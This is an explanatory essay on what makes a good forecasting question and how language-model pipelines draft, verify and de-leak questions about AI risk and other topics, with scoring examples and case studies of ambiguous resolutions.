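# Can Language Models Draft Good Forecasting Questions on AI Risk?

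## What makes a forecasting question good?

A forecasting question asks about a future event and has written rules and a date for settling its answer. "Will AI become dangerous?" does not qualify, because two honest people could look back from 2030 and disagree about the answer. "Will the European Commission fine an AI company under the EU's AI Act before January 1, 2028?" comes much closer. Forecasters answer with a probability, which is scored once the outcome is known. Metaculus, one of the best-known forecasting platforms, publishes such questions on science, politics and AI, combines the public's forecasts, and keeps a track record for each participant.

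Until recently, people wrote most forecasting questions by hand. Language models now write them too, mostly to test AI forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions in under a week. The same methods can produce questions about AI risk, meaning the chance that AI systems cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The standard for judging whether these questions are good comes largely from people who have seen handwritten ones go wrong.

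### The parts of a question

One real example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has …* (2025), from a public forecasting site that has since closed. AGI means roughly an AI system that equals or beats people at almost every kind of mental work. The rest of the title requires the government to claim AGI for its own country by July 31, 2026.

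The background follows the title. RAND's writers used it to summarise what the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had predicted about AGI, describe the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025, and note that neither country claimed to have AGI. The background helps a forecaster get started, but it doesn't determine the answer. Metaculus settles the answer by the resolution criteria, the written rules on which outcomes count as which answer, and likens them to a legal contract.

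RAND's question resolves Yes only if a declaration meets four conditions. An official source must make it in an official capacity, and the public must be able to find it. It must contain the term "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". It must also clearly state, as a formal announcement or major claim, that the government or an organisation in that country has achieved AGI. The criteria list eight exclusions, including a company's own claim, a funding plan, a claim of "superintelligence" that omits the required term, an offhand remark that "this is practically AGI", and a French official's statement crediting the United States with the achievement.

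The resolution source is the publication, dataset or authority used to determine the outcome. RAND named only major international news and official government sources, which is less precise than tying a question to a single published statistic. The last part of a question is its dates. RAND opened the question on December 19, 2025 and closed it to forecasts at 04:00 UTC on August 1, 2026, midnight in Washington. A question can resolve on a different date from the one on which it closes, though the two are often close. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), for example, closed and resolved on July 1, 2026.

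Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changing the wording of a question once it has opened, because people have already made forecasts based on the old text. Flaws that aren't caught during drafting therefore tend to remain.

### Resolution and annulment

Resolving a question, which means settling its answer under its criteria once the outcome is clear, takes work. Metaculus generally turns down questions that would need more than about 15 minutes of staff time to resolve, unless they are important enough. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert who, with AI help, resolved 100 model-written questions in an average of 13 minutes each.

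When a question has no fair answer, the platform may cancel it, which is called annulment. Nobody receives a score, so the forecasts are wasted. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when reality is unclear, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has vanished, and as "Annulled" when reality is clear but the question was not written to cover it. Bosse and colleagues use annulment for both, and this broader sense is more useful for judging drafts. In one of their cases, a US government shutdown stopped data collection, which was not the writer's fault. In two others, the permitted sources did not publish the required figure, and checking beforehand would have caught that.

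Hidden assumptions also spoil questions. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The author didn't know that Facebook already had one, so the question failed. Other questions can resolve Yes but have no way to resolve No. For example, a question on whether any company has secretly trained a dangerous model could resolve Yes after a leak, but if nothing leaks, it can't be resolved unless the criteria include a default answer.

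### What to ask of one question, and of a set

Bosse and colleagues list the qualities they wanted in single questions and in question sets, which are groups of questions that people publish or use together. They divided these qualities into primary ones, which they tried to optimise, and secondary ones, which they considered possibly desirable.

| Applies to | Quality | Meaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
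| One question | Unambiguously resolvable | The outcome leaves no room for argument about the answer | Primary |
| One question | Discriminates skill | Better research and judgement consistently earn better scores | Primary |
| One question | Timely resolution | The answer arrives soon enough to be useful | Primary |
| One question | Non-extreme base rate | Sensible forecasts do not all sit near 0% or 100% | Primary |
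| One question | Interesting | Depends on who reads the forecast | Secondary |
| One question | Decision-relevant | Depends on who has to decide what | Secondary |
| A set | Representative | Success on the set goes with success at real forecasting work | Primary |
| A set | Diverse | Topics and question types vary | Primary |
| A set | Appropriate difficulty | Scores spread out, with no floor or ceiling | Primary |
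| A set | Sufficient size | Real differences between forecasters show through the noise | Primary |
| A set | Independent outcomes | One event does not decide many answers | Primary |
| A set | Controlled difficulty | Forecasts fall in all parts of the probability range | Secondary |
| A set | Varied time horizons | Some answers arrive soon, others late | Secondary |

A well-known check for the first quality is the political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what you meant. Metaculus' guidelines include an example about AI that fails: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant would see everything the system ever did and still have to ask what counts as a goal, and how to tell a supplied goal from one that arose on its own.

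A clear question can still fail if its source disappears, so Metaculus advises writers to name a fallback. Under its approval checklist, writers should also decide whether a question is about the source or about the world. For example, a question on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic concerns the organisation's behaviour. A question on whether a year was the hottest on record according to NASA concerns temperature, so another good dataset could replace NASA's.

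Real uncertainty and reward for skill are different properties of a question. The roll of a fair die is uncertain, but no amount of research helps predict it. Bosse and colleagues put "Will Apple's stock price exceed $X on date Y?" in the same class because, they argue, nobody should expect to beat an efficient market systematically. Conversely, skilled people may understand the subject of a question with a 1% chance of Yes much better than others do, yet get nearly the same scores.

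Ranking decision-relevance as secondary makes sense for a benchmark, which is meant to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, but for questions about AI risk it should come first. A regulator or safety researcher wants an answer because it might change what they do, or at least what they believe about a larger question (this is called the value of information). A set of questions about AI risk also needs to cover the different kinds of risk. Forty questions about chip exports may be varied enough to test a forecaster's grasp of trade policy and still leave out biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

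### When the qualities conflict

A person worried about AI presumably most wants to know whether AGI will exist, but that question fails the clairvoyance test because AGI has no agreed definition. RAND's note on its question lists three: one from Google DeepMind researchers pegged to an unskilled human's performance, one from OpenAI based on most economically valuable work, and one from the ARC Prize Foundation about tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. RAND therefore asked about a declaration of AGI instead, and told forecasters to consider political incentives along with technical progress.

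That made the question resolvable, but a government announcement is not a reliable sign that AGI exists. A government could announce AGI for prestige when no such system existed, or a system could meet all three definitions without any government announcing it. A question about whether the phrase "artificial general intelligence" will appear on the White House website by July 31 could be settled in a minute, but almost nobody would have reason to care about the answer.

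RAND's question still leaves some ambiguity. If a president tells a reporter "we have AGI now", it is unclear whether that is a major claim of achievement or an offhand remark. Metaculus advises against making a question depend on whether someone says particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms, because public figures under pressure choose vague language and the resolution then satisfies nobody. "AGI" is not well defined, so RAND's question, though careful, goes against this advice.

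This problem also arises outside AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, notes in its guide to forecasting that scorable questions have to be specific and often end up narrow, while decision-makers want answers to broader questions, such as whether US-China competition will intensify. The usual remedy is to break up the broad question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes dividing a strategic issue into smaller parts and looking for specific questions under each. This helps only to the extent that the answers to the specific questions bear on the broad one, which someone has to judge.

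### Scoring forecasts: the Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score: the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with Yes coded as 1 and No as 0. For N questions, with forecast f and outcome o on each:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that don't. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The forecaster's score is the average of these, about 0.163. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

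A forecaster's score depends heavily on the questions. About 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. On a set where 2% resolve Yes, the same method scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but is little evidence of skill. Raw scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 on their benchmark in October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, scored 0.134 on Bosse and colleagues' set, but this doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was the better forecaster.

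A question set also has to be large, and its outcomes independent, to show which of two forecasters is better. If every event has a true 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. But the worse forecaster gets the better score on the 30% of questions where the event doesn't happen. It takes about 340 independent questions before the gap of 0.01 is twice its standard error. If many of the answers depend on one event, such as whether a particular bill passes, it takes far more.

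### Why drafting matters more now

For a long time, good probabilities were the scarce thing in forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues still found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, outperformed every model they tested. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which tend to require judgement about one-off events. The institute claimed only parity, and noted that the comparison relied on an extrapolation because its human forecasts dated from 2024.

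Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized that weakness. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter. It objected that the 2024 group had mostly worked alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters do best in teams that revise as news comes in. It also pointed out that Metaculus' professional forecasters were still outperforming AI.

That lead has since shrunk to almost nothing. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) compared ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. People still held the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so near-parity holds only for the best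 systems.

The parity result also covers only standard questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on these, but lists conditional questions ("if this law passes, will that happen?") and questions about AI progress among the open problems. Both people and AI have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a short list of famous problems in mathematics) that year, and it did. Since many questions about AI risk depend on the pace of AI progress, the parity result may only partly apply to them.

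Even so, forecasts now take much less time and money to produce. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who forecasts for a living and works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. He thinks the harder problem may now be using the forecasts, because a decision-maker can seldom choose what to do from the probability of one isolated outcome. Much of that problem comes from how questions are chosen and worded. For example, an AI forecaster could give a calibrated 2% probability on RAND's declaration question, and a regulator would still learn nothing about what the AI systems themselves can do.

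## How does a language model turn a text into a forecasting question?

The simplest way to get forecasting questions from a language model is to show it a few good ones and ask for more. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They gave a model six example questions and some topic tags, such as "Brazil" or "NBA", and had it propose titles. After removing titles that were too similar, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write resolution criteria and a date for each one, then check that the criteria were clear and matched the title. This produced 1,000 questions due to resolve by or in 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

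That was enough for Paleka and colleagues, who were testing whether an AI forecaster's probabilities contradict each other. If a forecaster gives two parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election, the error is clear before anyone knows who won. But the model wrote the questions from memory, which covered only events up to the end of its training data. The researchers gave it the current date so that it wouldn't write questions about things that had already happened, but the date gave it no information about what had happened since its training data ended.

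Most later pipelines start from a text, which researchers call a seed, and many also let the model search the web. They differ mainly in whether the seed points to something that hasn't happened yet or reports something that has.

### Looking forward from the news

Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 seeds. They took 1,800 news articles from GDELT and 200 from Media Cloud, two projects that collect news from around the world. They did not filter the articles by topic, and the articles were at most about two weeks old. The other 500 seeds were written explanations of long-range revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.

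They had found that a model without a seed text tends to propose topics too broad to resolve, or to get facts wrong because it knows too little about current events. It also repeats itself unless somebody works hard to prompt it for variety. Seed texts help with all three problems and let the user choose the subject, for example by supplying texts about AI risk.

An agent, meaning a model that can search the web and decide what to look up next, reads each seed and proposes one to seven proto-questions. A proto-question conveys the general idea of a question, but its wording is too loose to resolve. Bosse and colleagues told the agent to propose only questions that would resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025, and whose answers somebody could look up by December 31. They also wanted questions on which two good forecasters might differ by 20 percentage points.

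The web search was essential. In earlier experiments without it, models wrote questions that seemed sound but were flawed, such as whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026. They also invented resolution sources. Outdated knowledge is probably a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects, since what a model knows about which AI systems exist and which laws are in force is always some months old.

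A second agent then turns each proto-question into a full question with a title, background and resolution criteria. Most of its instructions concern two requirements, that it define every important term and that a source exist on the resolution date. If the question is whether Putin and Zelensky will meet, the agent has to say what counts as a meeting. If a term is too hard to define, the agent can use a narrower substitute, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours for "war" between China and Taiwan. One question the instructions warn against is whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion according to some consultancy's report. The consultancy may publish the report months too late, or never.

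Suppose, for example, that the seed is an article about a state bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents. The proto-question might be "Will the incident-reporting bill become law this year?" The refining agent would have to identify the bill by number, decide whether taking effect without the governor's signature counts, give a start date, an end date and a time zone, and link to the legislature's own page.

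The agent may also change what the question asks. Bosse and colleagues told it to move numerical thresholds to where the outcome is most uncertain, so that a sensible forecast would ideally fall between 30% and 70%, and to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the proto-question. This makes sense for a benchmark but could make questions about AI risk much less useful. Someone worried about an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people may want a forecast because the probability is small and the harm is large. An agent following these instructions might lower the number of deaths until the probability was close to 50%.

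### The verifiers and what they let through

Each refined question then goes to four verifiers, which are separate agents that each judge one property.

| Verifier | What it judges | Ratings | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgement should improve a forecast | Bad, meh, good, great | Great |
| Ambiguity | Whether people reading the criteria and source would agree on the answer | Bad, meh, good, great | Great |
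| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the answer | Four levels, from "very certainly no" to "very certainly yes" | Very certainly yes |
| Triviality | How likely Yes is, by a quick forecast | 0 to 100 | None in practice |

The resolvability verifier has instructions to open the named source, confirm that the relevant column or section exists, and report the current value if there is one. Its top rating means it estimates a better than 95% chance that a future agent could resolve the question. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98% as trivial, but kept them because there were so few.

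The refining agent worked on all 14,073 proto-questions generated from the 2,500 seeds. After the verifiers' checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 remained, or about one in nine.

Throwing away so much makes sense if checking a question is much easier than writing a good one, which the whole design assumes. It also has to be affordable. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary by FutureSearch, which built the system, acknowledges that running so many agents is expensive but puts the cost far below that of forecasting the same questions at expert level. The verifiers still miss some problems. The two questions from the previous section whose permitted sources never published the required figure had both received the top rating for resolvability.

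None of the 12 topic groups in the finished set is about AI, and Bosse and colleagues name AI development and biosecurity as subjects for future work. Their yields are therefore for general news, and the share passing could be higher or lower with seeds about AI risk.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much faster forward-looking system. Every day it collects news from 125 websites and writes questions that resolve the next day, some from templates and some from an agent's search for suitable events. It then checks dates, removes duplicate and conflicting questions, and selects for variety. It can also identify where a forecaster does badly and direct new questions towards those weaknesses. The one-day wait is convenient for training a forecaster, but it rules out most questions that anyone would want to ask about AI risk, because those take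 months or years to resolve.

### Starting from the answer

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted to train models to forecast, which takes tens of thousands of questions with known answers. Waiting for that many events to happen would have taken too long. But a released model's training data ends at a fixed date, so the model can be trained to forecast later events that have already happened. The team could therefore take articles that report an outcome and have a model write the question somebody might have asked beforehand.

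One example comes from a July 2025 article on Ukrainian politics. The question is who will become the new prime minister by July 17. The background mentions only that parliament is due to vote, and the resolution criteria cite parliament's official announcement. The answer, stored separately, is Yulia Svyrydenko.

They preferred questions with short written answers over yes-or-no questions, because a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and training then rewards bad reasoning along with good. Short written answers also help because articles mostly report things that happened, so a yes-or-no question drawn from an article will usually resolve Yes. Paleka and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, when they wrote a second set of questions from news articles. To address it, they had a model replace the main subjects of a question with similar ones, so that a question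 about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest led to others about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane and Turkey's wheat and hazelnuts. Another model with web access then looked up the answers.

Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025 by five outlets, including CNN and Forbes. The language model DeepSeek-v3 wrote three questions from each article, with answers copied word for word from the text. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked that the article supported both the question and the answer, that the question was forward-looking, and that the answer was definite by the publication date. If several questions from one article passed, the model kept the best one. The finished training set is called OpenForesight.

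| Stage | Questions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 744,963 | 100% |
| Validity check | 295,274 | 40% |
| Choice of the best question per article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Removal of answer leakage | 150,500 | 20% |
| Removal of numerical answers | 62,279 | 8% |
| Removal of questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

The validity check rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly settle the question in favour of the stated answer. Chandak and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the remaining questions because their answers were numerical, even though they had asked for names and places.

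A stronger writing model seems to produce more usable questions per article. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which generated a small validation set, cost about ten times as much as the model used for the main set and followed the instructions better. It produced 207 usable questions from 500 Guardian articles, about twice the main set's rate of one question for every five articles. The two sets drew on different news outlets, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

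### Answer leakage

A model that sees the answer while writing a question can easily give it away. If the background to the Ukrainian question said that Svyrydenko was already choosing a cabinet, forecasters would already know the answer. Chandak and colleagues explicitly told the writing model to avoid such answer leakage, but over 40% of the questions that passed selection still contained the answer word for word.

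They removed leaked answers in two steps. First, Llama-4-Maverick scanned each question's title, background and criteria, and either replaced words that gave away the answer with generic ones or rejected the question. This dealt with about 90% of the cases. Then an ordinary text search discarded every question that still contained the exact answer. More than 60,000 of the 157,260 questions must have had the problem, but the two steps discarded only 6,760, so most were rewritten and kept.

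To see how much this mattered, they trained the same model on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

An exact text search can't find a hint that doesn't include the name. If the background called the likely winner "the current economy minister", only the model's own scan could catch it. The 40% therefore covers only the most obvious leaks, and the true share was probably higher.

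Dates can also give away an answer. News outlets often report events late, so the event a question asks about may already be widely known when the article appears. Chandak and colleagues used the article's publication date as the resolution date unless the writing model proposed an earlier one. They made no further checks on the training data because these would have cost too much.

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) handled dates more carefully in *FutureSim*, which adapted the recipe for a benchmark covering January to March 2026. One question they discarded asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a measles meeting on April 13, 2026. The body had named Mexico in January, but a model with web search concluded that an attentive reader could have worked out the answer by November 11, 2025. Canada had just lost its measles-free status by then,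 and only the United States and Mexico were still approaching the limit.

They therefore had models search for the earliest date on which public evidence settled each answer, and moved the resolution date to match. They also removed questions that models could answer confidently using only search results up to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, since the recorded answer might be mistaken. This process produced 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles, or about three for every 100 articles. Removing the questions that models got wrong presumably removes some good ones too, because a correct answer can be hard to find. That would matter for AI incidents described only in a court filing or a technical report.

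### Writing from the past without hindsight

Even with better dates, these questions still exist because something happened and a journalist reported it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) object in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that all question sets made this way contain events chosen after the fact. Their benchmark, FABENCH, appeared in October 2026 and combines features of both approaches.

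Agents look through calendars and news from before a chosen past date, July 1, 2026 in the first release, for events that were still pending on that date. Some are scheduled, such as company earnings and official statistics. For these, a template supplies the wording and a fixed rule sets the threshold, so knowledge of the outcome can't influence it. One such question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. Other questions concern one-off events such as elections, drug approvals and product launches. Another agent then checks that each question is unambiguous, was still open on the chosen date and reveals nothing from after it. Many outcomes are already known when the agents write the questions, so a forecaster can get a score immediately, but the outcomes should not influence which questions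 the agents choose.

The first release doesn't fully meet this standard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people did some of the work by hand and that agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions. The agents searched the open web in the first round, which covered geopolitics, sport, culture, health and weather, but used only sources from before the chosen date in the second.

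Of 292 drafts, Wang and colleagues released 254, discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. They also added 33 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They kept 87% of their drafts and Bosse and colleagues kept 11%, but these rates are weak evidence of which drafts were better. Many of the FABENCH questions follow a template based on a published schedule, and they had to pass only one reviewer, which could not search the web. Bosse and colleagues required the top rating from three separate web-searching agents.

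### From research papers to questions about AI risk

In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) applied the forward-looking approach to AI risk, using software from FutureSearch. The seed texts are much longer than news articles. They include a think tank's report on AI agents capable of cyberattacks, a paper measuring how long a task AI can complete, an essay and a podcast interview on AI and biological weapons, a research fellowship page from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and an unpublished source on laboratory leaks.

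The pipeline has 13 stages. The first eight write and check the questions, and the other five forecast them and build a report. The program first extracts the text and splits it into pieces of roughly 16,000 characters, following the paper's sections where it can. For each piece, a web-searching agent writes ten proto-questions, each with a deadline and tied to a particular claim. A ranking step keeps the best two from each piece. The next stage ranks all the remaining questions by how uncertain the outcome is, whether public data will settle it and how much real forecasting it takes. A priority score then favours questions that seem important and neglected, and another stage removes questions that resemble those from earlier runs.

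An agent then refines the remaining questions by adding background, resolution criteria and links to sources. Bosse and colleagues refined every draft before judging it. Hillebrandt's order leaves fewer drafts to refine, but models judge most questions on their first rough wording, so an important idea that is hard to phrase may be rejected before it is refined.

After refinement, each question goes through three checks, which are more lenient than Bosse and colleagues' verifiers. It needs only 60 out of 100 for clarity, a score that reflects whether ten independent readers would agree on the outcome, and only "probably yes" for resolvability. A preliminary forecast below 2% or above 98% flags the question but doesn't remove it, which helps with AI risk because some of the most important outcomes are very unlikely.

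Hillebrandt then adds a three-part adversarial review, which Bosse and colleagues don't have. One agent acts as an expert reviewer and marks the question as sound, in need of revision or fatally flawed. Another looks for ways the question could fail, such as loopholes, extreme but plausible outcomes or a source that disappears, and rates the danger as low, medium or high. If either finds a serious problem, a third agent must rewrite the question or drop it. For a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the second agent might point out that a victim may never disclose whether AI was involved.

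Typically, 60–80% of the questions pass the review unchanged, and the revising agent rewrites or drops the rest. This pass rate is hard to interpret because the reviewers are models, few questions reach the review, and Hillebrandt reports no comparison with human reviewers.

The largest project, on cyber risk, began with 75 proto-questions. The quality ranking left 15, the priority score left 5, and the duplicate check, verification and review left 3. Most questions are therefore cut before the adversarial review, when they are judged on whether they are interesting enough. The six sources produced 16 finished questions in total. Hillebrandt puts the starting pool at over 300, but the counts for the five published sources add up to only 122, and the unpublished source has no count. The share kept was about 5% or about 13%, depending on which total is right.

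A typical run across all six sources costs $15–30, including forecasts. Hillebrandt also gives a cost per question, which ranges from $1–2 with the cheapest models to about $20 with the best model at every stage. Sixteen questions at $1–2 come to $16–32, so the total for a typical run seems to assume mostly cheap models. With the best model throughout, sixteen questions would cost about $320. Both totals are low enough for people to produce questions about AI risk in quantity.

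The pipeline can run without human help, though Hillebrandt envisions an analyst reading the final report before publication. We don't yet know whether the questions will resolve cleanly, because their deadlines fall in late 2027.

### What each design can ask

These pipelines were built for different jobs, and the most important difference is whether the outcome exists when the model writes the question.

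| Pipeline | Seed | Outcome at the time of writing | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | Recent news and company forecasts | Still open | Comparing AI forecasters |
| Chen and colleagues | The day's news | Still open, for one day | Training and testing a forecaster |
| Chandak and colleagues | An article reporting the outcome | In front of the writing model | Training a forecaster |
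| Goel and colleagues | An article reporting the outcome | In front of the writing model | Testing how forecasters update |
| Wang and colleagues | News and calendars from before a past date | Often known, but meant to be hidden from the writing model | Testing forecasters without a wait |
| Hillebrandt | Research and commentary on AI risk | Still open | Informing people about AI risk |

A pipeline that starts from a reported outcome can only produce questions whose answers are already known, which is a severe limit for AI risk. It could produce questions about AI laws that have passed or break-ins that investigators have traced to an AI system, but not about whether an AI-enabled attack will black out a major city before 2029, because no article reports the answer. The question set would omit the harms that people worry about most, because they have not happened.

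Even for smaller harms, the question set would give a distorted picture. Suppose ten companies each run a risky test, one test goes wrong, and newspapers report only that one. A model using those articles could write several questions about the failure and none about the other nine tests. A forecaster trained on those questions might learn that risky tests usually go wrong. Swapping one company for another, as Paleka and colleagues did with harvests, would help only if somebody could find out how the other tests went.

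Forward-looking pipelines don't have this problem, but their seeds still limit the questions they produce. News articles lead to questions about bills, court cases and product launches that are already under way. A research paper can describe a danger that no journalist has covered yet, which is a good reason to start from papers. However, Hillebrandt notes that papers with few concrete predictions yield few usable questions. This is likely to be a real constraint for questions about loss of control, because much of the writing on that topic argues about what advanced systems might do without giving dates.

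It also takes a long time to find out whether a question about the future was any good. Bosse and colleagues waited about three months, and Hillebrandt's readers will have to wait until the end of 2027. Wang and colleagues' method could shorten the wait. Someone could run Hillebrandt's stages on AI risk papers from early 2025, let the agents see only what was public then, and count how many of the resulting questions can now be resolved without dispute. The model writing the questions would need training data that ended before then, because later data might include the outcomes. The test would therefore measure a weaker writer than the models available now. None of the six pipelines has been tested this way on AI risk.

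## What goes wrong in the questions that models write?

Many defects in model-written questions also appear in questions written by people, such as terms with many possible meanings, like "AGI", and resolution criteria that leave too much out. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, warns against both. Other defects come from how language models work. A model doesn't know about recent events unless it looks them up, and it can write fluently about data that nobody collects. It also often has to give every question a deadline that suits the people running the pipeline.

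Answer leakage mostly affects questions written from a known outcome. The other defects can appear in the output of any pipeline. The examples come from war, politics, business and entertainment, but the same checks apply to questions about AI risk.

### Four chatbots on the war in Ukraine

*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes a test that Good Judgment ran in late 2025. The company gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt and had them draft questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, without a pipeline to check their work. Adler, who leads Good Judgment's question team, considers war a harder test than asset prices or interest rates, where question writers can rely mostly on public data.

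| Model | Typical fault | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Favoured questions about action by the United Nations | Russia can veto anything in the Security Council |
| Gemini | Assumed exact data on casualties and positions, wrote too much, and defined its sources inconsistently | Nobody has the data, and the criteria can contradict themselves |
| Claude | Set a 50% threshold for US and EU sanctions | It never said how to measure sanctions |
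| Grok | Assumed too much data, and often asked what could only be settled long after the fighting | The answer comes too late for policymakers |

This is weak evidence about how often models make such mistakes. Good Judgment used one prompt on one topic, and Adler doesn't give scores, the number of drafts, the model versions or a comparison with questions that people wrote from the same prompt. Adler also writes forecasting questions for a living and admits to caring about being replaced. Knowing the faults is still useful, because anyone can check a draft for them.

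### Sources that don't contain the answer

The simplest defect is a resolution source that doesn't exist. A model's training data contains many sentences with the phrase "according to a report by", and the model can complete one with a title that sounds right. Bosse and colleagues had this problem before they added web search. Even with search, a model may base a question on a report that nobody has promised to write, like the consultancy's report on AI investment.

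A poorly chosen source often shows in the link, which may be missing or may lead to an old file instead of the page where new figures will appear. A monthly publication is a much safer source than a one-off report. Some questions don't need a particular source. Every major newspaper would report the Dalai Lama's death, so Bosse and colleagues let a question about it rely on "credible reporting", with a few examples.

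A question may also cite a real source that lacks the required figure, as did two of the 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues' expert resolved by hand. The problem is easy to miss because search engines often show a similar number from another source. When Bosse and colleagues had agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolve all 1,499 questions, the agents tended to accept such numbers without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from another model, Opus 4.5, which was used when the Gemini agents disagreed.

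Giving the model a source article doesn't always help either. Many of the drafts that Chandak and colleagues generated with a model failed because the article didn't clearly support the stated answer, and two in five articles yielded no valid question.

A reviewer can check for this defect by opening the source and looking for the latest value. If last month's figure isn't there, next month's probably won't be either. The reviewer can also check when the figures come out. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asks whether coal would supply at least 16% of US electricity in October 2025, according to a monthly government report. Their questions were supposed to resolve by December 31, so this one could resolve on time only if the October figures were out by then.

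Gemini's questions about casualties had a different problem. They passed the clairvoyance test, but no source could have settled them, because neither army publishes an exact and trustworthy count of its dead. Models may be prone to writing such questions because they learn from histories that give precise death tolls for battles, though researchers established many of those tolls years later.

A question may be impossible to resolve if it depends on a figure more precise than any published so far, or if the only people who know the figure have a reason to hide it. Questions about war can avoid both problems by using a count that an organisation already publishes. Bosse and colleagues' set includes one on whether the UN's tally of aid trucks collected from Gaza's crossings would reach 2,170 in December 2025, or 70 a day. The answer tells a forecaster less than a full account of the war would,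 but somebody can look it up.

### Terms and thresholds with no clear meaning

Everyday words often seem clear until a borderline case comes up. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. People had traded over $200 million on the question. Polymarket leaves contested cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. They settled on No, and many traders protested.

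Two platforms can interpret the same word differently. According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi both took bets on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively.

Even a question about whether somebody will say a particular word can be ambiguous. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) begins with a Kalshi market on whether an American football announcer would say "turf". The announcer said that a player "turfs him up", and the price of Yes jumped from 25%. Whether "turfs" counts as "turf" depends on rules that most people wouldn't think to write.

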